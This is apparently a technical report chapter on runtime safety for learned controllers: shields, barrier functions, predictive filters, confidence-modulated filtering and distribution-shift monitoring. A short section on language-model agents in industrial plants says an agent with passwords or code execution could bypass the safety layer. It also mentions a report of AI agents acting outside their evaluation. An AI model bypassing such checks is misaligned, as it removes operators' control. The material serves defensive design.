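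Fixed limits on single commands also don't prevent harmful combinations of commands. A chemical plant might permit its AI component to start a pump and to close the valve downstream of it. Either command may be harmless alone, but a pump that runs against a closed valve can overheat. Small changes can also add up. If each command may raise a temperature by at most 1 °C, twenty commands can raise it by 20 °C unless the total is also capped.

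Software that keeps a vehicle inside a geographic boundary has to allow for stopping distance. A drone flying at 10 m/s that can slow down at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, so its software has to start braking at least that far from the boundary. Enforcing the boundary can also conflict with other protections. Hobbs and colleagues consider an aircraft with separate systems for avoiding the ground and for staying inside a permitted area. If the aircraft handles the more urgent danger first, it may avoid the ground by flying out of the area. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both problems, but it would take much more time and money to develop.

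### Action masking and shields

Many learned components choose from a short list of actions. Action masking removes the forbidden actions before the component chooses. Suppose a driving network has logits of 4 for "accelerate", 1 for "hold speed" and 0 for "brake", so that softmax gives accelerating a probability of 94%. If a rule forbids accelerating near a crossing, the software sets the "accelerate" logit to minus infinity whenever the car is near one. The probability of accelerating becomes zero, and the probabilities of holding speed and braking rise to 73% and 27%.

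A shield uses a formal specification to determine which actions to mask. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In one example, the program learns when to open and close the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank so that the heater uses little energy. The specification requires that the tank never overflow or run dry, and that each valve setting last at least three seconds to limit wear.

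Engineers build the shield in five steps:

1. They write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The formula G(level < 100), for example, means that the level is always below 100 litres.
2. They write a simplified model that includes everything the surroundings might do. Here, up to 1 litre flows out every second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open.
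3. A program combines the rules and the model into a game. The environment chooses the flows, the controller chooses the valve setting, and the controller loses if the tank breaks a rule.
4. The program finds every state from which the controller can avoid losing forever, whatever the flows are.
5. In each of these states, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

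The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve then has to stay open for three seconds, in which 6 litres may flow in and none may flow out. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because 3 litres may flow out before the valve can open again. A fixed list of commands would permit "open" and "close" at any level. The shield can prevent a harmful sequence of individually permitted steps if the rules and the model cover it.

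A shield can block unsafe actions or correct them. A blocking shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the component a list of safe actions before it chooses. A correcting shield, which they call post-posed, checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. A correcting shield also works with a finished component whose developers did not plan for one. The component can rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

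With a correcting shield, trainers must decide what reward to give an unsafe action that was never carried out. They can penalise it or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the trained component may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place during operation. The pendulum network described earlier shows how much a component can come to depend on such protection.

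In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. It was still crashing into walls at the end of training without a shield, but with one it never crashed and learned faster. The shield's only information about the surroundings was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. In a submarine video game, a shield enforced two rules about surfacing without changing how well the program played.

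The main drawback, according to Alshiekh and colleagues, is that engineers need at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. If the water pressure rose and 3 litres a second flowed into the tank, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and cause an overflow. The shield's guarantee wouldn't apply, because the model doesn't include this rate of inflow.

A more recent shield adjusts its limit during a trip. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simulated car a safety budget. Each action has a cost that depends on how close the car comes to other vehicles, and the basic limit on the next action is

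limit = remaining budget / remaining steps.

With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the first action may use up to 0.1. If actions use more than the shield estimated and the car has used 8 after 50 steps, the limit per action falls to (10 − 8)/50 = 0.04. The shield lowers the limit further in dense or suddenly changing traffic.

Tomashevskiy tested the shield on four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic. The average collision rate fell from 0.082 without the shield to 0.007 with it. The reduction ranged from 84% at intersections to 96% on a racetrack. The car often came closer to other vehicles with the shield than without it, so keeping a larger distance does not alone explain the improvement.

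The shield's guarantee limits the estimated cost of each action but doesn't directly limit collisions, so the remaining collisions don't contradict it. The guarantee also assumes that the cost estimate is accurate and that an alternative action within the limit always exists. Another weakness is that the formula could let a car that had incurred no cost in 99 steps use its whole budget on the last one, unless the adjustment for traffic prevented it.

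### The constraint set and the safe set

The tank's shield works because the game has a limited number of states. For systems whose position and speed vary continuously, engineers often use a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes any that would take the system outside a safe set of states.

The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule. In some of these states, such as when a speeding car is two feet from a wall, a violation is already unavoidable. The safe set excludes these states. The recoverable set of a backup controller is one example of a safe set.

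A safe set has to be forward invariant, which means that a system that starts inside the set stays inside it. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, define this for a set S and a system with a given controller as

if x₀ is in S, then x_k is in S for all k ≥ 0,

where x_k is the state after k steps. A related property, control invariance, requires only that every state in S has some permitted action that keeps the system in S. The filter's job is to choose such an action.

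For the braking car, let d be the distance to a stationary obstacle, v the speed and a the strongest deceleration. Ignoring the delay before the brakes act, the spare distance is

h = d − v² / (2a).

The safe set contains every state in which h is at least zero. A car at 15 metres per second that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 metres to stop, so an obstacle 38.75 metres ahead leaves a margin of 20 metres. While the car brakes fully, its distance to the obstacle and its stopping distance shrink by the same amount. The margin stays at 20 metres, so the set is forward invariant under full braking.

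### Finding the nearest permitted action

A filter could wait until the margin is almost gone and then brake hard. A control barrier function allows it to intervene more gradually by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. The function is h itself, and Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, give the condition for a system that acts in steps as

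h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(x_k), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

The rate γ is the largest share of the margin that the system may use up in one step. If the margin is 20 metres, it may shrink by at most 2 metres at a rate of 0.1 and by at most 10 metres at a rate of 0.5.

| Rate γ | Largest loss in the first step | Smallest margin after one step | Smallest margin after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 m | 18 m | 11.8 m |
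| 0.5 | 10 m | 10 m | 0.6 m |
| 1 | 20 m | 0 m | 0 m |

The margin never becomes negative if every action meets the condition. A car travelling at 15 metres per second without braking loses 1.5 metres of margin per step if it checks ten times a second. With a rate of 0.1, the filter lets the car continue without braking until the margin falls below 15 metres. With a rate of 0.5, it does so until the margin falls below 3 metres, and then has to intervene more sharply.

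At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise (u − u_proposed)², subject to h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(x_k).

Here the action u is the strength of braking. Suppose the margin is 12 metres, the rate is 0.1 and the network's command is not to brake. The margin would shrink by 1.5 metres, but the condition allows it to shrink by only 1.2. The filter therefore applies the weakest braking that meets the condition, about 1.2 m/s². If the network's command had been 3 m/s², the filter would have left it unchanged. A Simplex system, by contrast, either applies the network's command or hands control to the backup controller, which might brake at the full 6 m/s².

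Hobbs and colleagues note that repeated switching between two controllers can wear out machinery and feel abrupt to passengers. In their simulations of a vehicle accelerating towards an obstacle, barrier filters intervened more gradually than switching did, but were slightly more cautious.

Zeng and colleagues explain that a smaller rate is safer but may leave the filter with no action that meets the condition, while a rate that is too large may have no effect until late. Suppose a cyclist is riding towards the car at 5 metres per second, so that the margin shrinks by 0.5 metres per step even if the car brakes fully. At a margin of 20 metres, a rate of 0.1 permits this loss, but a rate of 0.01 permits only 0.2 metres, which the car cannot achieve by braking. Even with the larger rate, no action meets the condition once the margin falls below 5 metres. The function h was valid for a stationary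 obstacle, and a moving one requires a different function.

Finding a suitable h is the main difficulty for more complicated systems. Schoellig and colleagues describe Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from the forbidden states to find all the states from which a system can still avoid them. It gives nearly the largest possible safe set but needs a grid covering every combination of position, speed and other quantities. With 100 grid points for each quantity, two quantities need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. A barrier function can take less computation to find, but it usually covers only part of the largest safe set.

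### Filters that check for a backup plan

A predictive safety filter avoids computing a large safe set in advance. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a filter that looks for a complete backup plan each time the component proposes an action. A plan of N steps has to meet three requirements:

- The first action is as close as possible to the proposed one.
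- Every state and action along the way obeys the rules.
- The plan ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still in a safe place.

If a valid plan can begin with the proposed action, the filter lets that action through. Otherwise it applies the action closest to the proposed one that can begin a valid plan. It searches again at the next step, so the system might never carry out more than the first action of any plan. A car at 15 metres per second needs 2.5 seconds to brake to a stop, so at ten steps a second its plan must cover at least 25 steps.

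When the filter finds no new full-length plan, it searches for one that is a step shorter. Such a plan must exist if the model is exact, because the rest of the previous plan is still valid. If the filter has to shorten the plan at every step, the system eventually reaches the final safe set, where a simpler controller keeps it safe.

Schoellig and colleagues compare this with model predictive shielding, which simulates one fixed backup controller from the state the proposed action would lead to, rather than searching for a plan. If the simulation breaks a rule, the shield uses the backup controller immediately. This takes less planning, but a shield that simulates only braking will reject an action even when the car could still steer around the obstacle.

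Barrier functions can also be combined with planning. Zeng and colleagues note that a plain rule against hitting an obstacle doesn't affect a plan until the obstacle is within the plan's reach. They therefore require every step of the plan to meet the barrier condition, which makes the vehicle react earlier without a longer plan. In a simulated race, a car using this method overtook other cars on both sides while keeping to its target speed.

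### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee behind a safety filter is a mathematical statement of the form "if these conditions hold, the system never leaves the safe set". The conditions are:

- The system starts inside the safe set.
- The filter receives the correct state, or an estimate with a known limit on its error.
- The model correctly predicts the effect of each action.
- Disturbances, such as wind or a slope, stay within the limits that the engineers assumed.
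- A permitted action exists, and the computer finds it before the next command is due.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small deviations from the model can cause a predictive filter to fail. They add a second optimisation problem with softened rules, which always has a solution and guides the system back to states where the original filter works. The system may break a rule while it recovers.

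Engineers can account for disturbances by requiring the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within assumed limits. There are infinitely many possible disturbances within those limits, but Hobbs and colleagues show that checking the extremes is enough for many systems. If a slope can change a car's acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction, the filter checks +0.5 and −0.5. The guarantee doesn't cover a hill steep enough to change the acceleration by more than that.

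The computer must also solve each problem before the next action is due, which leaves less than 0.1 seconds in a car that acts ten times a second. A barrier filter for one step is often quick, but a predictive filter for a complicated vehicle has to plan many steps at once. Hobbs and colleagues recommend having a backup controller ready in case the filter finds no solution.

Errors in the measured state are harder to handle. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) describes two common remedies. One is to use the best estimate and add a safety margin to the barrier condition, but such filters tend to permit collisions as the error grows. The other is to accept only actions that are safe for every state the system might be in, which can make a robot too cautious. If it can't tell whether an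 obstacle is slightly to the left or right of its path, steering either way may be unsafe in one of the two cases.

Rober and colleagues combine the two remedies. Their filter assumes the worst case for how the situation would develop without control, and uses the best estimate for the effect of the robot's action. After choosing an action, it can check whether that action is safe for every state within the error limit. A faster version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network but has no formal guarantee. They tested this version on a Unitree Go2, the type of four-legged robot used in *PROOF*. The robot crossed a field of obstacles despite position errors that caused it to hit one when it used a standard barrier filter.

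### A perfect filter and a missed pedestrian

A safety filter can fail when the perception system misses a pedestrian, just as the switching logic in Simplex can. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and a parked lorry 100 metres ahead. The camera network detects the lorry but misses the pedestrian. The filter has a perfect model of the brakes, solves every problem on time and uses a rate of 0.1.

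| Distance to the pedestrian | Actual margin | Margin the filter calculates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 11.25 m | 81.25 m |
| 18.75 m | 0 m | 70 m |
| 0 m | Collision | 51.25 m |

The car loses 1.5 metres of margin per step if it doesn't brake. With the correct margin of 11.25 metres, the filter would permit a loss of only about 1.1 metres, so it would begin braking at once. With the calculated margin, it permits a loss of more than 5 metres at every step. The car passes about 20 checks in two seconds and hits the pedestrian at full speed. A larger allowance for errors in measured distance wouldn't help, because the filter has no measured distance for the pedestrian.

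*Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that standard barrier filters implicitly assume full perception of the environment. An independent sensor can supply distance measurements the filter lacks, but the simple laser discussed earlier would also cause many unnecessary stops.

A safety filter can also work directly from camera images. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) starts with a barrier filter that has access to the true positions and speeds of obstacles, then transfers its behaviour to a filter that needs only colour images. The second filter doesn't depend on a separate obstacle detector, but it is a learned component, so it may also miss a pedestrian.

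Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, accept that errors will occur and limit their probability. They train one network to compress camera images into short lists of numbers and another to predict how each action changes the list. A classifier estimates which lists correspond to forbidden states. Conformal prediction bounds the errors of the predictions and the classifier, and the planner stays far enough from forbidden states to allow for these errors.

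The method limits the chance that any prediction error in a plan of T steps exceeds its bound to δ, by allowing a chance of δ/T at each step. For a limit of 10% over 20 steps, this is 0.5% per step, which requires at least 199 calibration examples. In simulated and physical tasks, including navigation and handling flexible objects, the method was safer and succeeded more often than other planners. The guarantee is only probabilistic and assumes that errors in operation follow the same pattern as those in the calibration data.

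### Language models that issue commands

A language model can output almost any text, so engineers need to restrict what a plant or robot accepts as a command. They can require typed commands, which have a fixed form. A command to change a temperature, for example, might consist of a device name, a number and a unit. Conventional software rejects any output that doesn't fit this form, then checks the values in the remaining commands. AESOP, the drone system described earlier, similarly lets its language model choose only from a list of prepared responses.

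*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model agent for an industrial plant that supplies very dry air. The test plant uses a commercial drying unit, air-handling unit and chiller. A programmable logic controller, a conventional industrial computer, runs the equipment. The agent may change some of the setpoints, which are the target values that the controller tries to maintain. Every command goes through a single write path, where a safety layer checks in order:

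1. whether the agent may change this setpoint
2. whether the new value is within the permitted range
3. whether a person has recently changed something in the plant
4. whether the change respects the plant software's limits on absolute value, step size, change per hour and total change, and the waiting time between changes

If the command passes, the safety layer writes the value and reads it back from the plant. It records every command, including those it refuses. The third check stops the agent from immediately working against an operator.

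Limits on total change keep small steps from adding up to a large change. An agent allowed to change a temperature by 0.5 °C every ten minutes could raise it by 3 °C in an hour without breaking the limit on a single step. An hourly limit of 1 °C would stop the agent after two such changes each hour, and a limit on the total would prevent it from continuing hour after hour.

These checks run outside the language model. An instruction in the model's prompt, such as "never set the temperature above 60 °C", is weaker protection because the model may not follow it. The safety layer also has to be the only route to the equipment. If the agent has a password for the plant's control software or can run its own programs on a connected computer, it may be able to bypass the checks. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had acted outside their evaluation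 in July.

A command can pass every fixed check and still be wrong for the current state of the plant. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a temperature setpoint that is within its permitted range but unreachable because the cooling system is already at full power. Engineers need a model of the plant to detect this problem, for example by simulating the new setpoint before applying it. The agent might then propose reducing production instead of demanding more cooling.

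In the same tutorial, conventional controllers handle fast control by continuously comparing measurements with the setpoints and adjusting the equipment. The language model only chooses new setpoints, or a route between operating modes that engineers have defined. It is the wrong tool if the plant has to react within milliseconds, if existing rules already cover the faults, or if the possible faults are few enough for a conventional program to handle them all.

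## Can confidence decide how tightly actions are restricted?

Designers can combine a confidence trigger with a safety filter so that the range of permitted actions narrows gradually as confidence falls. Used separately, the trigger is usually an on-off switch, and the filter usually keeps the same strictness for the whole trip. With the two combined, the braking car's network could use almost all of the safety margin on a familiar street, but the filter would intervene much earlier on an unfamiliar one.

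A safety filter and a confidence score each leave a gap when used alone. The filter checks where an action would take the car, but not how well the network drives on this kind of road. The car stays safe either way if the filter's assumptions hold, but a filter strict enough for bad conditions also slows down a network that has driven the same street thousands of times. A confidence score estimates how well the network can handle the road, but it doesn't measure danger.

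*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes an early novelty-based switch for a robot that steered by camera using a neural network. When an autoencoder detected an image unlike the training data, the robot went back to a simpler, safe behaviour. In familiar surroundings, the robot drove 50% faster with the network than with that behaviour. With a switch like this, the robot loses its whole speed advantage whenever an image passes the novelty threshold, even if the image is only slightly unfamiliar.

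### A filter with adjustable strictness

Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, make the adjustment gradual. They distinguish the filter's ODD, where its assumptions about things like friction hold, from the conditions in which the network is competent. The two need not coincide. Their method has three parts:

- A monitor computes a confidence score β between 0 (no trust) and 1 (full trust).
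- A graded family of filters runs from permissive to strict. Whatever the network proposes, a stricter filter never leaves a smaller safety margin than a more permissive one.
- A schedule picks a filter from the family at every step, and lower confidence never selects a more permissive one.

Engineers can adjust how strict a filter is in several ways, for example by making it brake harder or intervene at a larger margin. Borquez and Fisac vary the rate γ of a control barrier function. This rate is the largest share of the margin that the car may use up in one step. Their schedule sets γ to 0.08 at no trust and 0.55 at full trust.

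The braking car loses 1.5 metres of margin per step at 15 metres per second, so a filter with rate γ does not intervene until the margin falls to 1.5/γ metres. This threshold is 18.75 metres at no trust and 2.7 metres at full trust. With a linear schedule, a confidence of 0.5 would give a rate of 0.315 and a threshold of 4.8 metres.

The safety guarantee survives these changes because every filter in the family provides it. If γ_k is the rate at step k, the margin h after n steps satisfies

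h_n ≥ (1 − γ_0) × (1 − γ_1) × … × (1 − γ_{n−1}) × h_0.

None of the factors is negative, so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative, whatever rates the schedule picks. Inside the ODD, even a meaningless confidence score can only make the car slower than necessary. But every filter in the family must always permit at least one action. This holds for a car facing a stationary obstacle, because full braking keeps its margin constant.

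### The racing test

Borquez and Fisac tested the idea in a simulator for small autonomous racing cars. The network turned laser scans into steering and speed commands. It had been trained on five tracks with left-hand corners of at most 85 degrees, and the test used three harder tracks with corners of up to 135 degrees, including right turns. An autoencoder trained on the network's laser scans supplied the confidence score. The filter calculated how much clearance the car would have if it braked to a stop while steering straight, fully left or fully right, and used the largest of the three values.

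The filter assumed a friction coefficient of 1.05. The researchers ran 60 laps per method at that value, which was inside the operational design domain (ODD), and another 60 at 0.6 without changing the filter's assumed value.

| Method | Crashes inside ODD | Mean lap time inside | Crashes outside ODD | Mean lap time outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Strict filter (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
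| Permissive filter (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Confidence-modulated filter | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The permissive filter also ran out of time on two laps outside the ODD. The modulated filter was as safe as the strict one in both conditions and faster, but only by about 4% inside the ODD and less than 2% outside it. Using the strict filter everywhere would have lost little on these tracks. Sixty laps without a crash are also consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 5%, if the laps are independent. Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary.

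The laser scans contain no information about friction, so the confidence score could not respond to the slippery track. The score fell at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and those corners were also where the wrong friction value mattered most. Lowering friction from 1.05 to 0.6 lengthens braking distances by 75% and cuts the highest possible cornering speed by about a quarter. The filter's friction value was just as wrong on the straights, but the car had enough margin there to tolerate the error.

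### When confidence stays high and the model is wrong

Borquez and Fisac state that this works in general only if the network is more likely to act unsafely where its confidence is low. Outside the ODD, confidence must also be low wherever the filter's model is wrong. Confidence can be low there because the surroundings are unfamiliar, as in the racing test, or because the model's error pushes the vehicle into unfamiliar situations.

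This can fail. Suppose the braking car is travelling at 15 metres per second along a familiar street towards a stationary lorry. The network has learned on dry roads that it can leave braking until the last 20 metres. A thin film of oil has reduced the car's strongest braking from 6 to 4.5 m/s², but the camera image looks normal and the confidence score is 1. The car now needs 25 metres to stop, while the filter, which still assumes 6 m/s², calculates 18.75 metres.

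At full confidence, the filter first intervenes about 21.5 metres from the lorry, too late to stop the car, which hits the lorry at about 25 km/h. At zero confidence, the filter would have started braking 37.5 metres away and the car would have stopped in time, but nothing triggered this stricter setting. The car's unusual approach to the lorry might eventually lower the confidence score, but by then the car would be too close to stop.

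A different camera network would not solve this if the camera can't see the oil. Filters that work on compressed images have the same limitation. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) identifies a central assumption of these methods, that the compressed image contains the features that matter for safety. To estimate friction, engineers would need another source of information, such as wheel-slip measurements.

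Making the filter stricter also can't help if an obstacle goes undetected. In the earlier example of the missed pedestrian, the car would not have braked even at the strictest rate of 0.08.

### Adjusting a filter by its own errors

Since confidence in the network can miss errors in the filter's model, another option is to measure those errors directly. Adaptive conformal inference provides a way to do this. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed it for data that changes over time, where ordinary conformal prediction loses its guarantee. After each prediction, the system checks whether the true value fell inside the predicted range. It widens the next range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. The rule is

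α_{t+1} = α_t + λ × (α − err_t),

where α is the target miss rate, α_t is the rate the system currently uses to calculate its range, λ is the step size, and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. The two balance if one prediction in ten misses. A larger step size adapts faster but makes the ranges fluctuate more.

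The long-run miss rate approaches the target for any data. With these settings and a starting value of 10%, the difference after T predictions is at most 181/T. This limit falls below one percentage point after about 18,100 predictions, or half an hour at ten a second. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream of data. With the same starting value, the system could miss 23 times in a row before the rule made the range unlimited. At ten predictions a second, a car travelling at 15 metres per second would cover about 35 metres in that time.

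*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the rule to a filter that has learned to estimate how safe each proposed action is. One step later, the filter checks its estimate against the new camera image. If its safety estimates have been too high, it raises the threshold that the next action must pass. The filter replaces an action that fails with one from a learned safe controller, so it is still an on-off switch, but its threshold changes.

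In a simulated navigation task with fixed and movable obstacles, the task controller alone spent 287 of 1,000 steps in states that the learned filter rated unsafe. A fixed threshold reduced this to 140 steps, and the adaptive threshold, with a target of 10%, reduced it to 20. But the car also reached fewer goals, averaging 5.9 per run with the controller alone, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive one. In a simpler simulation with random disturbances to both speed and steering, the adaptive threshold reduced unsafe steps only from 3.4 to 2.4 per run of about 600 steps.

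These counts depend on the same learned estimates whose errors the method is meant to correct. The guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call soft, also covers the estimates rather than actual collisions. On the oily street, the method would help only once the car had braked or turned, because driving at constant speed gives little information about grip.

### Barrier functions that adapt to uncertainty

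*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strictness of a barrier filter according to the driving network's uncertainty. Five networks predict the outcome of each action, and the filter uses both their disagreement and the spread of bad outcomes that each predicts. The filter relaxes its condition below the 95th percentile of uncertainty and tightens it above that point, twice as fast beyond the 97.5th percentile.

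At simulated junctions without traffic lights, one version of the system had collisions or other violations in 4.5% of runs, compared with 21.1% for a standard learned driver. In denser traffic, the rates were 7.9% and 35.3%. A method that switched to a recovery controller at a fixed threshold got stuck in 42% of runs in ordinary traffic, whereas the adaptive system got stuck in 3.2%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the filter, because Li and colleagues also trained their driver to avoid rare bad outcomes and corrected errors in the filter's model.

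Li and colleagues relax the barrier condition by adding an allowance instead of changing its rate. If the margin is zero and the allowance is 0.5, the condition permits a margin of −0.5 at the next step, unless the correction for model errors cancels the allowance. A network that is confident but wrong could therefore take the car out of the safe set even inside the ODD, a risk that the graded family avoids.

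Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, use uncertainty differently. In their system, four networks predict how safe and how fast the vehicle would be with each of many candidate rates. The system discards a candidate if the networks disagree too much, or if any of them predicts too much risk in the worst 1% of outcomes, and then chooses the fastest of the rest. It measures confidence in the predictions about the filter, not the competence of the component that drives the vehicle.

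The table shows how often simulated vehicles reached their goal among 24 to 60 obstacles, with 1,000 trials per entry.

| Vehicle | Low fixed rate | High fixed rate | Adapted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 22.7% | 16.7% | 93.6% |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 0% | 1.6% | 96.7% |
| Drone in three dimensions | 14.7% | 46.4% | 99.7% |
| Car-like vehicle | 3.6% | 0% | 93.4% |

None of the vehicles with adapted rates collided. Part of the improvement may come from other differences, since most of the fixed-rate systems planned several steps ahead while the adaptive ones used a one-step filter.

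A lower rate is not always safer when a vehicle has limited acceleration and turning speed. At the low fixed rate, the wheeled robot collided in 42.9% of its trials and the car-like vehicle in 93%, and the drone moving in a vertical plane ran out of permitted actions in 96.5%. Borquez and Fisac's definition excludes filters that run out of permitted actions, so engineers have to make sure this cannot happen before they let a confidence score choose the rate. Kim and colleagues face a related problem when no candidate passes their tests. Their system then gradually lowers the rate, which they acknowledge does not guarantee safety.

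### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) adds unfamiliar situations to the set of states that the filter must avoid. The robot has a world model, a network that compresses camera images and predicts how they will change after each action. Such a model can be badly wrong about events missing from its training data. In one example, the data never showed a car entering a forbidden area, and the model predicted that a car driving in would jump to a safe place.

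Several networks therefore repeat each prediction, and the filter counts a step as a failure if they disagree beyond a conformal threshold. It then works backwards from all failures, known and unfamiliar, to find the states from which the robot can still avoid them. The filter can steer the robot away before it reaches an unfamiliar situation, whereas a plain novelty switch reacts only once the robot is in one. In a simulated driving task, loosening the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

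In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of attempts without a filter, 30% with a filter that covered only known failures, and 20% with a filter that also covered unfamiliar predictions. The broader filter overrode 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for the narrower one, and attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%. On a real robot playing Jenga, the filter also reduced failures when the researchers replayed 50 sequences of commands that had toppled the tower.

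Seo and colleagues guarantee only a limit on how often the threshold flags familiar data, and they assume that no unknown disturbances occur during operation. The oily street would violate that assumption. Huriot and colleagues add that this approach can be too cautious because it keeps a robot out of unfamiliar but safe places.

Some of that caution may come from how a filter represents the scene. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares filters that let through the same share of hazards. A filter with its own image encoder, trained only to separate safe from hazardous actions, blocked about half as many safe actions as one that used the planner's compressed images. The advantage disappeared when the filters were set to miss 20% of hazards, a rate far too high for most safety-critical uses.

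## Do these mechanisms still work under distribution shift?

A protection can work under one kind of distribution shift and fail under another, depending on what information it uses. On the oily street, the camera images looked normal, so the confidence score stayed high while the filter overestimated how well the brakes would work. Many other shifts change the images but don't affect the brakes.

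### Four kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct output. Engineers can split the joint distribution of the two in either of these ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) × p(x) = p(x|y) × p(y).

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines three kinds of distribution shift by which factor changes. A fourth kind occurs when the input contains objects that fit none of the network's categories.

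| Kind of shift | What changes | Example in the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | p(x) changes, p(y\|x) stays the same | A loose mounting makes the camera vibrate and blurs its images |
| Changed class frequencies (label shift) | p(y) changes, p(x\|y) stays the same | Pedestrians are far more common outside a school at closing time |
| Changed relation between input and outcome (concept drift) | p(y\|x) changes, p(x) stays the same | The brakes wear out, so the same view of a pedestrian now calls for earlier braking |
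| New kind of object | y includes something the network has no category for | Electric scooters appear in a city after training ended |

Covariate shift can come from inside the vehicle as well as from unusual weather. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a blurred camera and two software modules that use different temperature units.

A change in class frequencies can make confidence scores inaccurate even when every image is of a familiar kind. Suppose pedestrians and posts are equally likely to produce a certain blurry shape. If 10% of these objects in the calibration data are pedestrians, a well-calibrated network labels the shape "post" with 90% confidence. Outside the school, half of them might be pedestrians. The network would still give the same label with 90% confidence, but it would be right only 50% of the time.

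### What a monitor can learn from inputs alone

Suppose the brakes wear out while the streets look the same. A monitor that receives only images computes some function T(x) of them. Since p(x) hasn't changed, the distribution of T(x) hasn't either, so collecting more images won't reveal the wear. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) concludes from this argument that no monitor can detect pure concept drift without outcome data. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which studies models that rank company shares, proves that no combination of the scores for individual predictions can detect pure concept drift better than chance.

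The other three kinds of shift normally change the distribution of inputs, so a monitor can detect them in principle. It can detect changed class frequencies only over many inputs, because each image looks ordinary on its own. It can detect a new kind of object only if its features distinguish that object from familiar ones, and a network may well represent a person on an electric scooter the same way it represents a pedestrian.

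A system needs outcomes to detect concept drift. A car gets some of these almost immediately, for example by comparing requested and achieved deceleration, but in medicine they can take much longer. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing first for changed class frequencies and, if none are found, for a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. It acknowledges that the necessary labels are expensive and slow to obtain.

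### Why confidence can fail together with the network

A network usually computes its output and its confidence from the same features, so losing some of them can make both wrong. Suppose it recognises pedestrians mainly by the edges of their legs, and fog blurs those edges. The remaining features resemble those of an empty road, so the network outputs "clear road" with high confidence and the monitor does not trigger the fallback.

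*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of confidence methods under distribution shift. In one set of tests, photographs were distorted in 16 ways at five levels of intensity, and both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling fitted on undistorted images gave a low calibration error on other undistorted images but a much higher one on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles of ten separately trained networks degraded least, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Larger single networks did no better than the original ones under medium or heavy distortion, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from their size. When networks were trained on handwritten digits, most methods gave high confidence on images from an entirely different collection.

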